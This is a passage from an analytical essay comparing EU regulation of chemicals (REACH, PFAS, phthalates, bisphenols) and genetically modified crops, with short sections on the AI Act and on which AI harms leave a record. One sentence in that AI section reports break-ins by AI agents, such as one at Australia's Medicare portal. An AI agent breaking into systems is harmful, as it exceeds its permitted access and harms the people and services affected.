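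Argentina's experience hints that lighter rules help local developers. Since 2015 its regulators have treated a gene-edited plant with no foreign DNA as a conventional one. Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020) found that foreign multinationals had developed most of the country's genetically modified crops but few of the edited ones, which came mainly from local firms and public institutes. Two of the three researchers had worked on the regulatory system they were studying. Gene editing is also cheaper than older methods, so the rules don't explain all of the difference.

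### Why companies value a predictable yes

REACH redirected chemical research, while EU crop law drove most research on genetically modified crops out of Europe. The cost of evidence does not explain the difference by itself, because delay and uncertainty about approval can also deter investment. Suppose a product will be worth $200 million on the day it launches, the evidence costs $40 million up front, and the company uses a discount rate of 10% a year. If approval is certain and takes one year, the project is worth about $142 million today, and doubling the cost of the evidence still leaves $102 million. If approval takes 13 years, as it did for Amflora, the value drops to $18 million. If the chance of approval is also only 50%, the company would expect to lose $11 million and would not start the project.

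A company can sell a chemical in the EU once its REACH registration is complete, but the makers of maize 1507 never received EU approval for its cultivation, even after satisfying EFSA. The two laws also affect demand for new products differently. When the EU restricts a solvent, painters still need one, so the restriction creates a market for a substitute. When the EU fails to approve a modified maize, farmers can buy conventional seed, so there is no similar demand for a new product.

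European trials were concentrated where companies could hope to sell their products. *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* counts 881 trials in the EU from 2002 to June 2020. More than half were of maize, and almost half took place in Spain, where farmers grow most of Europe's MON 810. Spanish governments have also been friendlier to the technology, which probably encouraged both the trials and the planting. Seed companies also kept applying to import modified crops because those applications usually succeeded.

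Parts of REACH are unpredictable as well. Firms complained to the European Commission that the authorisation process made it hard to plan, and some gave it as a reason to invest elsewhere. About 4% of suppliers of products containing listed substances said they had moved production out of the EU. The fall in American chemical notices also fits this explanation, because companies can't tell when the EPA will answer.

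### What researchers have measured about the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models resemble REACH registration more than crop approval, because a developer that has done the paperwork can release its model without waiting for permission. Experience with chemicals suggests that some researchers will move to compliance work, but that there will be no exodus. Nobody has data to test this yet, because the duties are recent and the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026.

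Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, attribute 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, with a margin of error from −4.0% to +9.7%. Using data from 33 countries for 2005 to 2023, they estimated how closely research spending, as a share of GDP, was associated with each of six factors. They then multiplied each estimate by the difference between the EU and the US on that factor to find how much of the gap it accounts for. The other five factors were fragmented capital markets (51%), the size of high-tech industry (48%), public research spending (34%), venture capital (12%) and market integration (8%).

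These shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap and the method cannot fully separate them. Some of the other factors also partly reflect regulation, since Europe's capital markets are fragmented largely because each country has its own rules on tax, securities and insolvency. The paper measures regulation with an OECD index of how far a country's rules restrict competition, for example through licensing and state ownership. The index does not cover AI, and the data stop the year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The 2% figure is therefore evidence against blaming European regulation in general for the research gap, but it does not measure the effect of the AI Act.

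In the same paper, Tomić and Dragičević count AI patent applications at the European Patent Office. Applications from the EU were 98% higher in 2021 than the average for 2016–2020, compared with increases of 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world. The Commission only proposed the AI Act in 2021, so these figures reflect at most how companies reacted to a draft. The paper also compares the EU with a weighted mix of American, British, South Korean and Swiss data. The EU did slightly better than this mix, but the gap was no larger than the gaps the same calculation produced for countries without such a law. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that one year of data cannot support a stronger claim.

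Patents are a particularly poor measure of AI innovation because developers tend to publish their methods or keep them secret. Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, show that the result can also depend on what is counted. Tomić and Dragičević found that privacy patents grew by 23% in the EU after the law took effect and by 47% in the US. When they counted only patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, the growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the US. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but a patent count would not have captured the loss.

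The clearest effect on AI so far is that some products have reached Europeans late or not at all. In the EU in 2024, Apple delayed its AI features until the following year, and Meta withheld its models that handle images as well as text. Meta's licence barred companies based in the EU from building on those models, although their American competitors could download them free. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's dispute with regulators was over the use of personal data, so neither decision was about the AI Act.

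## Harms avoided by chemicals rules

A company knows which product it stopped developing because of a rule, but nobody can name the people a rule saved from cancer. Researchers have to estimate how many cases there would have been without the rule, and for chemicals they have little evidence to base that estimate on.

Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in asbestos, so most people dying of it today were exposed long before REACH existed. Many of the cancers that REACH restrictions prevent would not have appeared until the 2030s or later. A restriction applies in every EU country at once, so there is no unregulated EU country to compare with. The United States is a poor comparison because large manufacturers often reformulate their products for both markets. Most available estimates of the harms avoided are therefore forecasts, which regulators usually made while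 deciding whether to adopt the rule.

### What ECHA counted

ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021) compiles the forecasts for 33 restrictions that the agency's scientific committees examined between 2010 and May 2020. The restrictions cover products such as lead jewellery, leather, tattoo ink and artificial sports pitches. By the end of 2020 the Commission had adopted 20 restrictions and was still considering others, so part of the forecast benefit came from rules that had not yet been adopted.

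To value a health benefit, an assessor estimates how many cases of a disease a restriction will prevent and multiplies that number by the value of avoiding one case. The value usually comes from surveys of what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay €35 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay €3.5 million to prevent one expected death. ECHA's reference values are €3.5 million to €5 million for a death from cancer and about €410,000 for the illness itself, so preventing ten fatal cancers a year is worth €39 million to €54 million a year. If the cancers would have appeared 20 years after exposure, discounting at 4% a year cuts the benefit to between €18 million and €25 million.

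ECHA could express the benefits in euros for only 12 of the 33 restrictions. Those 12 cost €0.5 billion a year and bring benefits of €2.1 billion a year from fewer cancers, allergies, cases of occupational asthma and disorders of sexual development. Another €1.2 billion a year goes on cutting emissions, mostly of substances that persist in the environment, which brings the total cost of the restrictions to €1.7 billion a year. ECHA measured the emission cuts in tonnes (95,000 a year, at a cost of roughly €12 a kilogram) and did not put a monetary value on them.

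ECHA's claim that benefits are four times costs therefore applies to less than a third of the total cost. But even if the emission cuts were worth nothing, the health benefits alone would exceed the total cost by about €0.4 billion a year. The median restriction costs €6 million a year, while the proposal on microplastics, tiny plastic particles that manufacturers add to products, accounts for up to €955 million.

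Some of ECHA's choices made the restrictions look less beneficial, such as using the highest cost estimate for microplastics and the lowest benefit estimate for skin allergens in textiles. But the agency also made them look better by leaving out proposals that its committees had advised against and by not checking whether the forecast benefits had occurred.

Cost forecasts are unreliable too. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with results for more than two dozen rules, mostly American, and found that regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. One reason was that some rules cut pollution by less than planned, which would have lowered the benefits as well.

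### The forecast that sold REACH

When the European Commission proposed REACH in October 2003, its impact assessment put the possible health benefits at €50 billion over 30 years, against costs of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. The Commission assumed that chemicals cause about 1% of all disease in the EU and that REACH would remove a tenth of that 1%. That would mean about 4,500 fewer cancer deaths a year, which the Commission valued at €1 million each, or €4.5 billion a year. Benefits of that size from the eleventh year through the thirtieth, discounted at 3% a year, total almost exactly €50 billion.

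The Commission's calculation assumed that REACH would remove a tenth of chemical disease. Nobody had measured that figure, and the Commission presented the calculation as an illustration. If REACH removed only a hundredth, the same calculation would give a benefit of €5 billion, about equal to the upper estimate of the cost.

ECHA's later figures suggest that the Commission's forecast was optimistic. If all of the €2.1 billion a year came from preventing fatal cancers, it would represent roughly 400 to 600 deaths a year at ECHA's values, far fewer than the 4,500 forecast. The figures are not directly comparable with the forecast, because they cover only restrictions, while the forecast covered the whole law, including registration.

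### What people's urine shows

Phthalates make plastic soft, and several of them disrupt the development of male reproductive organs in rats. The body breaks phthalates down within a day or so and excretes the products in urine, so researchers don't have to wait decades to see whether people are absorbing less of them.

Germany has kept frozen urine samples from students since the 1980s, so chemists can look for substances that nobody was testing for when the students gave the samples. In 1,162 samples collected between 1988 and 2015, typical levels of three phthalates (DEHP, DnBP and BBzP) fell roughly tenfold from their peak around 1990 (Koch et al., 2017). European rules probably contributed to the fall, since the EU first banned phthalates in some toys in 1999 and classified several as toxic to reproduction in the following years. Little of it can be due to REACH, whose broad restriction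 on four phthalates in consumer goods applied only from July 2020.

American levels fell as well, with weaker rules. Zota, Calafat and Woodruff (2014) compared national health survey data from 2001–2002 and 2009–2010 and found that traces of DEHP fell by 37% and traces of BBzP by 32%. Congress had banned both in toys in 2008, but companies had already begun to drop them after campaigns and bad publicity. Traces of DiBP, a closely related chemical that the 2008 law did not cover, tripled over the same period. DiBP levels also rose in Germany for a while, and began to fall only around the time the EU classified it as toxic to reproduction in 2009.

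These measurements are better evidence than the forecasts, but they measure exposure rather than disease. They support the conclusion that exposure to the chemicals regulators singled out fell, but that replacement chemicals offset some of the gain.

### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Chemists call this problem regrettable substitution, meaning the replacement of a hazardous chemical with one that turns out to be about as harmful. A company looking for a replacement tries a similar molecule first because it will probably work in the same machines, but the similarity also makes it likely to be harmful in the same way. The replacement has usually been studied less than the original, so the regulator has to start again.

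Bisphenol A, which mimics the hormone oestrogen, was the standard developer in thermal paper, used for till receipts. ECHA's economic committee concluded in 2015 that the costs of banning it in this paper probably exceeded the health benefits, though it noted that the harm fell on cashiers while everyone would share the cost. The Commission adopted the ban, which took effect in January 2020. Paper makers turned to bisphenol S, and ECHA's surveys found that the amount of paper coated with it roughly doubled between 2017 and 2018.

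Rochester and Bolden (2015) had already reviewed laboratory and animal studies and found bisphenol S about as hormonally active as BPA. In January 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern. Switzerland had avoided a switch from one to the other by banning both chemicals in thermal paper in December 2020. The EU took a similar approach to food packaging in December 2024, when it adopted a regulation that bans BPA and other bisphenols it has classified as hazardous.

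Regrettable substitution can happen without a ban. American manufacturers dropped BPA from baby bottles and many other products because parents wanted them to, and "BPA-free" became a selling point. Lehmler and colleagues (2018) found bisphenol S, a BPA substitute, in 89% of urine samples collected from Americans in 2013–2014. Counting only the fall in BPA would overstate what the European ban or American consumers achieved.

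### "Forever chemicals"

PFAS are a family of synthetic chemicals with carbon-fluorine bonds that hardly anything in nature breaks. Industry began making them in the 1940s. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, which makes them useful in frying pans, rainwear, firefighting foam and the manufacture of computer chips.

Manufacturers of PFAS knew about some of the chemicals' dangers decades before regulators did. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) studied internal documents that came out in lawsuits against DuPont and 3M. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that materials used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats, and by 1970 the company had evidence that PFOA, one of the two main PFAS, was highly toxic when inhaled. 3M found PFAS in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 1998 it told the EPA that PFOS, the other main PFAS, was in the blood of the general population.

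The best evidence on disease also came through a lawsuit. People sued DuPont because its West Virginia plant had polluted their drinking water, and the settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 of them. In 2012 the scientists in charge reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

The United States cut exposure to PFOS and PFOA mostly without bans. In 2000, under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. In 2006, the EPA persuaded eight companies to phase out PFOA by 2015. Between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, average levels of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% and levels of PFOA by more than 70%. Negotiation worked because there were only a few producers and they expected lawsuits and regulation.

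In 2009 DuPont began using a related chemical known as GenX in place of PFOA. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. ECHA listed it as a substance of very high concern in 2019, and in 2021 the EPA concluded that even very small daily doses could damage the liver.

The EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024. In May 2025 it announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give water companies until 2031 to meet them, and withdraw the limits for several other PFAS, including GenX. Some states have gone further, including Minnesota and Maine, which will ban nearly all products with intentionally added PFAS from 2032, except for uses that officials decide are currently unavoidable.

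### One at a time, or all together

The EU also began with individual PFAS. It restricted PFOS in 2006, then PFOA, and then groups of closely related chemicals. The latest group, a set of long-chain acids, has been added to its list of persistent pollutants (Générations Futures, *PFAS*, 2026). Separate rules for particular products arrived in 2026. Limits on PFAS in food packaging began to apply in August (Houba, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*, 2026), and other limits cover certain PFAS in footwear, clothing and cosmetics (Pinsent Masons, *PFAS restrictions in footwear, clothing and cosmetics come into force in EU*).

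In November 2026 the European Court of Auditors judged this approach a poor fit for the problem. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to its report *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). Restricting one takes five years on average, so officials working on 20 at a time would need 350 years to get through 1,400. Companies also often replace a banned PFAS with another. A third of member states made no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

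The European Court of Auditors also found that the "no data, no market" principle had largely not been applied to PFAS in practice. Most PFAS are not registered under REACH (Huppe, 2026, *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'*). One of these is PTFE, the non-stick coating sold as Teflon, which is exempt because it is a polymer.

Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed in January 2023 to restrict the whole PFAS family. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* calls it the most comprehensive restriction proposed under REACH. The first version sought a near-total ban. After a public consultation, the five countries examined eight more sectors and added significantly more exemptions, according to Linklaters' *Revision of EU PFAS restriction proposal*.

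ECHA's two committees considered different questions about the proposal and disagreed on exemptions. The risk committee, which finished in March 2026, considered a full ban more effective at cutting emissions than a ban with exemptions, though it made an exception for some protective equipment that workers need. National Law Review reports that the committee's version would ban manufacture, and sales of products containing at least 25 parts per billion of any one PFAS, 18 months after the law entered into force.

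The economic committee had to weigh emissions against the cost of doing without PFAS, which is low for ski wax and high for some medical devices. The committee could not yet say in its March draft whether a ban would be proportionate in some sectors, because the evaluation of those uses was not far enough along, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026). Environmental groups argued that officials should resolve such doubts in favor of precaution. EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS* (2026) calls for few exemptions with strict time limits.

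The committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began in July 2021 (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*). The opinion supports a PFAS ban with justified exemptions and time to develop alternatives, but the ban is not yet law. ECHA will send both opinions to the Commission before the end of the year, and the member states will then vote on the Commission's proposal (ECOticias, *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción*, 2026). The legislation is expected in early 2027 (Boursorama, *Polluants éternels*, 2026).

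The most quoted estimate of the harm from PFAS in Europe is €52 billion to €84 billion a year. Huppe describes it as healthcare costs, but the numbers match a 2019 study for the Nordic Council of Ministers in which most of the total is the value placed on early deaths, not hospital bills. That study relied on uncertain links between PFAS and death rates in whole populations. A ban would not save the full amount, since the PFAS already in soil and water would remain. The risk does extend beyond a few polluted towns. HBM4EU, an EU research programme, found that about 14% of the European teenagers it tested had combined blood levels of four PFAS above what the EU's food safety scientists consider safe.

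Restricting PFAS as a group stops companies from escaping the rule by altering a molecule slightly. It also lets regulators restrict a PFAS they lack data on, because the rule is based on persistence, which the whole family shares. The drawback is that some PFAS are probably much less harmful than others. Solid PTFE passes through the body almost unchanged, although making it and burning it can release more dangerous PFAS. A ban with exemptions deals with this by having officials judge a few dozen uses instead of more than a thousand chemicals, and it gives companies that want an exemption a reason to supply the evidence.

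### The search for false alarms

Regulators can also restrict chemicals that were never dangerous. Critics of the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, objected that it covered only missed harms. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation, and counted a case as a real false alarm only if somebody had suspected harm, officials had acted on the suspicion, and later evidence had shown that the action was unnecessary.

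Only four cases passed this test:

- the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not operate in people;
- restrictions on food irradiation;
- measures in 1971 against a maize disease that did not return as feared.

Hansen and Tickner judged that most of the other cases were real risks, remained scientifically unsettled, or had never led to regulation. In some cases, the real dispute was over replacing one risk with another.

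The result is useful against people who cite long lists of regulatory blunders, because most of those lists turn out to be wrong when checked. It does not show that 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken, since nobody drew the 88 from a list of all such measures. The test also makes false alarms hard to find, because a ban on a safe product ends most of the research that could have cleared it, and the case stays "unsettled" indefinitely. Missed harms are easier to find because people eventually become ill. The swine flu case was easy to judge because it was clear whether the epidemic had come.

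The agency's own examples of successful precaution have a similar weakness. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee counts five cases of precautionary action among the 34 case studies in the two volumes, including Europe's ban on growth hormones in cattle and its rules on modified crops. Neither product has been proven to harm consumers, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the hormone ban in 1998 because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. Another reader could list both as possible false alarms.

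The evidence on missed harms is stronger. In the case studies, decades passed between the first warnings and action on asbestos, lead in petrol and PCBs. Gee blames corporate opposition, as well as scientists who demanded very strong evidence before accepting that something caused harm. He also says the leaded petrol industry had a virtual monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s. More recently, only about 3% of a €28.5 billion EU research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went on studying their hazards.

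Officials acted quickly in three of the case studies, after only four to seven cases of illness each. Vinyl chloride, used to make PVC, caused a liver cancer so rare that a handful of cases among workers at one Kentucky factory in 1974 were very unlikely to be chance. The drug DES caused an equally unusual cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it while pregnant. Workers exposed to the pesticide DBCP realised that few of them were having children. If any of these substances had raised the rate of heart disease by 2%, it would have harmed far more people, but workers and patients would not have noticed.

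### Which AI harms leave a record

As with chemicals, the AI harms that people notice first are the distinctive ones. In hundreds of cases, judges have caught lawyers citing precedents that a chatbot invented, because anyone can look up a citation and find that it does not exist. Break-ins by AI agents, like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, leave traces in computer logs, but someone has to read the logs to find them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, relies mostly on news reports, so it mostly covers harms that journalists hear about.

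Harms that make a common problem slightly worse leave no distinct record. If slightly worse medical advice from a chatbot leads someone to see a doctor too late, the case looks like any other delay in seeking care. A victim of fraud usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message. A low incident count is therefore weak evidence that these harms are rare, just as a lack of identified patients was weak evidence that PFAS were safe.

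Developers have something like the urine samples, because they can study conversations on their own servers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Like the phthalate studies, this estimate measures exposure, and it does not show whether the chatbot made these people more or less likely to harm themselves. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who did not use it, or compare users before and after a change to the model.

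Germany's frozen samples were valuable because chemists could use them to answer questions that nobody had thought of in 1988. A law could require AI developers to keep a protected sample of users' conversations for independent researchers, although conversations reveal far more about a person than urine does. Nobody could collect such a sample from people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

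False alarms about AI are as hard to confirm as false alarms about chemicals. If a developer never releases a model because it seems dangerous, nobody finds out whether it was. GPT-2 is an exception because OpenAI eventually published the full model, and reported at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

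## Benefits, harms and forgone gains from modified crops

Modified crops offer a rare chance to check whether a restriction responded to a false alarm. Americans have eaten food made from them since 1996, while Europeans have eaten very little of it, so researchers can look for harm by comparing the two populations. They can also compare farms that grow the crops with farms that do not.

### Disease in America and Europe

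The most thorough review of the health evidence is *Genetically Engineered Crops: Experiences and Prospects* (2016), by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Their committee examined the chemical composition of modified crops, animal feeding trials, livestock health and human disease. If modified food were making many people ill, American rates of some disease should have turned upwards after 1996, when farmers began growing modified soybeans and maize, while British rates should not have.

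The committee found no such pattern. Between 1975 and 2011 some cancers became more common and others less so, with no visible change around 1996 and similar trends in Britain. Autism diagnoses and food allergies rose in both countries. Coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, also rose in both, but the rise began before 1996. Gluten comes from wheat, rye and barley, and at the time nobody grew modified versions of those crops commercially. The committee had only American figures for kidney disease and obesity, so its evidence on those conditions was weaker. Overall it found no sign that the modified foods on sale were riskier than their conventional counterparts.

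Comparing trends can rule out a large effect but not a small one. If modified food raised the rate of a cancer from 100 to 105 cases per 100,000 people a year, nobody would see it in these graphs, because better screening can change the recorded rate by more than that. The committee also noted that cancers take years to appear. It wanted researchers to look for new allergies after a crop goes on sale, as a National Academies report had recommended in 2004, but nobody had started.

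The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) also concluded that biotechnology is "not per se more risky" than conventional plant breeding. It summarized more than 130 projects by over 500 independent research groups across 25 years. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* reports that the EU's rat trials of NK603 maize, which used 1,160 animals, found no adverse effects, in agreement with EFSA's earlier assessment. As far as anyone can tell, Europeans avoided no illness by not eating modified food.

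### What farmers gained

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of modified soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, yields were 22% higher than for conventional crops, farmers used 37% less pesticide, and their profits after costs such as seed and spray were 68% higher.

These averages combine results for two technologies. Insect-resistant crops, called Bt crops, make their own insecticide using a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Herbicide-tolerant crops let a farmer spray the whole field, usually with glyphosate, and kill only the weeds. Klümper and Qaim found very different results for the two.

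| Change compared with conventional crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2% (could be chance) |
| Cost of pesticide | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64% (could be chance) |

Yield gains were also 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where small farmers lose more of their crop to insects. European farmers resemble American ones more than Indian ones, so the 22% average overstates the yield gains Europe gave up.

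The type of publication made nearly as much difference. In Klümper and Qaim's statistical model, a farm survey of an insect-resistant crop in a rich country would find a yield gain of about 18% if published in a journal and about 6% if published elsewhere. They note that the studies published outside journals include campaigners' reports that fall short of scientific standards. But journals may also be more likely to publish striking results. Industry funding had no significant effect.

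Farmers who buy new seed may already be better farmers than those who don't, which makes the seed's own effect hard to isolate. A trial in Bangladesh avoided this problem by randomly choosing which farmers received Bt aubergine. Their yields were 50% higher and their pesticide costs 40% lower, according to *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, a review in *Science* by Noack, Engist and colleagues (2024). The review also cites Hansen and Wingender, who compared national yields before and after adoption and found large gains for cotton and maize but none for soybeans or rapeseed. For the United States, the National Academies committee found no definite link between engineered traits and rising yields, according to Food Tank's *Controversial GMO Study Finds No Adverse Effects on Human Health* (2016).

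These results are compatible because a built-in insecticide raises yields where insects were eating the crop, but American farmers already controlled many pests by spraying. Many soybean growers adopted herbicide-tolerant varieties because they made weeding cheaper and simpler.

Less spraying also spared some farmers from poisoning. In a Chinese survey for 1999, 22% of farmers growing conventional cotton reported pesticide poisoning, compared with 5% of those growing Bt cotton. By 2001 the gap had narrowed to 12% versus 8%. The National Academies committee took these figures seriously but warned that they rely on farmers' memories, and that the farmers who chose Bt cotton may have been more careful in general.

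Europe's forgone income from modified crops looks modest. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that the crops have raised farm incomes worldwide by $385 billion since 1996, or $106 per hectare. Brookes works for a consultancy, and seed companies helped pay for earlier editions of this estimate. Even if the estimate is accurate, ten million hectares of modified crops in Europe would add about $1 billion a year to farm incomes, roughly 0.2% of the value of EU farm output.

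### Resistant weeds, resistant insects and drifting weedkiller

The harms that did occur came mostly from how farmers used the crops. Suppose one weed in a million survives the herbicide glyphosate, and each survivor leaves ten resistant offspring the next year. If the farmer uses only glyphosate, after six years there will be as many resistant weeds as there were weeds in total at the start. American farmers planted glyphosate-tolerant soybeans, cotton and maize on the same land year after year, and by the mid-2000s Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, was surviving glyphosate in Georgia's cotton fields.

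Farmers responded by using more weedkiller. Noack and colleagues cite a study finding that modified crops at first reduced the toxicity of American pesticide use, but that it later rose, partly because of resistance. According to Robinson (2025), writing for the campaign site GMWatch, Stone, Kranthi and others concluded in 2025 that pesticide use worldwide had risen after the crops arrived. Stone and colleagues explain this as a Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Part of the increase may have happened anyway, since farmers also planted more land.

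Seed companies responded to the resistant weeds by engineering crops that tolerate dicamba, an older weedkiller that can evaporate after spraying and drift onto other fields. The Department of Agriculture cleared dicamba-tolerant soybeans in January 2015, but the EPA did not approve a less volatile form of dicamba for them until November 2016. Monsanto sold the seed in the meantime, and some farmers illegally sprayed the old form. In 2017, with the new form on sale, drift damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans. Noack and colleagues report that such damage also speeds up adoption of tolerant seed, since planting it is the surest way to protect a field from a neighbour's dicamba.

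The most serious health claim is about water. As glyphosate-tolerant soybeans spread in Brazil, Dias, Rocha and Soares (2023) compared births downstream of the new soya fields with births elsewhere. They found higher infant mortality downstream and estimated about 500 extra infant deaths a year. The design is good because people downstream did not choose what farmers upstream sprayed. But fertiliser and soil also wash into rivers, and scientists still disagree about glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as a probable carcinogen, a judgment of hazard, while EFSA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people.

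Insects also evolved resistance to the toxin in Bt crops. The EPA had foreseen this and required farmers to plant a refuge, a block of ordinary crop near the Bt crop. The few insects that survive the toxin will then probably mate with the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene and die if the plant makes enough toxin.

Refuges worked well against the European corn borer but much less well against the corn rootworm, because the Bt maize aimed at it makes too little toxin to kill rootworms with one copy of a resistance gene. In 2002, most of the EPA's scientific advisers recommended that refuges for this maize cover half of a farmer's maize land. The agency required only 20%, and by 2009 Iowa farmers were finding resistant rootworms in their fields.

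### Would European regulators have caught these harms?

The EPA could require refuges because it regulates the insecticide a plant makes. No agency had the same power over a plant that merely survives a weedkiller. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that the Department of Agriculture could not use the extra spraying as grounds to keep regulating glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa, because its powers covered only plant pests. The EPA first attached a plan for managing resistant weeds to a weedkiller for these crops in 2014, about a decade after the weeds had become a serious problem. It added restrictions on dicamba after the damage, and federal judges annulled its approvals in 2020 and 2024. In July 2025 the EPA proposed allowing the spraying again.

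The environmental assessment that European law requires before planting must cover indirect harm, including harm from changes in how farmers manage the crop. To test for such harm, researchers in Britain split more than 200 fields, sowed half of each with a herbicide-tolerant crop and the other half with a conventional one, and counted weeds and insects. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and butterflies in tolerant sugar beet and rapeseed than in the conventional crops. They found more weeds in tolerant maize, because farmers were using harsher weedkillers on the conventional maize.

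European regulators would therefore very probably have identified resistant weeds as a risk, and EFSA did raise this risk when companies applied to grow glyphosate-tolerant crops. They also anticipated resistant insects. In Spain, growers of MON 810 maize sow refuges, and EFSA has reported no failure to control the corn borer. Dicamba is harder to judge because a separate EU law covers the weedkiller, so officials could have approved the seed and the spray at different times, as the Americans did.

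But the crop law does not cover conventional crops. No authority had to approve the spraying programmes on English wheat that have produced blackgrass resistant to several weedkillers. Varah and colleagues (2020) estimated that this resistance costs English farmers about £400 million a year.

### Estimating what Europe gave up

Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimated that growing modified crops in Europe would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of emissions from EU farming. They reason that higher yields in Europe would reduce the farmland needed elsewhere, sparing forests that store carbon. Land use accounts for more than 84% of the reduction, according to ISAAA's *GM Crops' Benefits to Fight Climate Change May Be Underestimated*.

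The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours genetically modified crops, gives the study's assumptions in its summary, *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*. They are that insect resistance raises yields by 9.7% and herbicide tolerance by 6.5%, that Europeans adopt the crops as widely as Americans have, and that every extra tonne grown in Europe replaces a tonne grown elsewhere.

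The last assumption matters most. If each extra European tonne replaced only half a tonne abroad, the saving would be about half as large. Cheaper crops can increase consumption, and higher profits can encourage farmers to clear land. Noack and colleagues cite a study that found more deforestation in the parts of Brazil that gained most from modified crops. The French site Inf’OGM, a critic of the crops, describes another study, which estimated that modified crops had increased emissions because farmers planted about 15% more land with them.

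The assumed yield gains are also generous for some crops. Rapeseed accounts for 9 of the 33 million tonnes, but Hansen and Wingender found no yield gain for rapeseed. According to the summary, European adoption would also encourage other countries to follow, which would add to the saving but is not included in the estimate. The saving is probably real but smaller than 33 million tonnes, and even the full figure is less than 1% of the EU's total emissions.

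### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has added genes that make the grain produce it too. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. About half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) tried to measure the losses from delaying Golden Rice in India. In their model, a government weighs the health benefits against the cost of introducing the rice and a "perceived cost" that nobody can observe, such as the political damage from angering opponents. The government does not know whether the perceived cost is real, and can wait to find out. Because India had not approved the rice, they calculated how large the perceived cost must have been to justify waiting, and found it was at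 least $199 million a year. They estimated the health lost over the decade at about 1.4 million life years.

The $199 million is therefore the smallest amount that would make India's delay look rational. It does not measure what officials feared, and the model would give the same figure even if the rice had been late for other reasons.

The rice was late for other reasons as well. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have planted it from 2002. But the first version contained at most 6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the version with more than 30 was not published until 2005. Breeders later had to abandon their leading line. Bollinedi and colleagues found in 2017 that its inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, which left an Indian variety stunted and low-yielding. The replacement line was still in confined field trials in March 2016. The National Academies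 committee rejected the claim that the rice had been ready for over a decade. If no good variety existed before 2013, regulation cannot have caused the loss of 1.4 million life years by then.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had caused some of the technical problems. Because regulators approve each insertion of DNA separately, developers chose one line early and bred it into local varieties instead of testing many lines side by side. This is a fair point, since one bad line would have been less of a setback if approval were cheaper. They also conceded that the Philippines had reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means, but expected the problem to last longer in India. Conventional breeders have also had some success with an orange sweet potato, which raised children's vitamin A intake in Uganda and Mozambique.

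The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court there revoked the permit, citing the lack of scientific consensus on its safety.

### Europe's influence abroad

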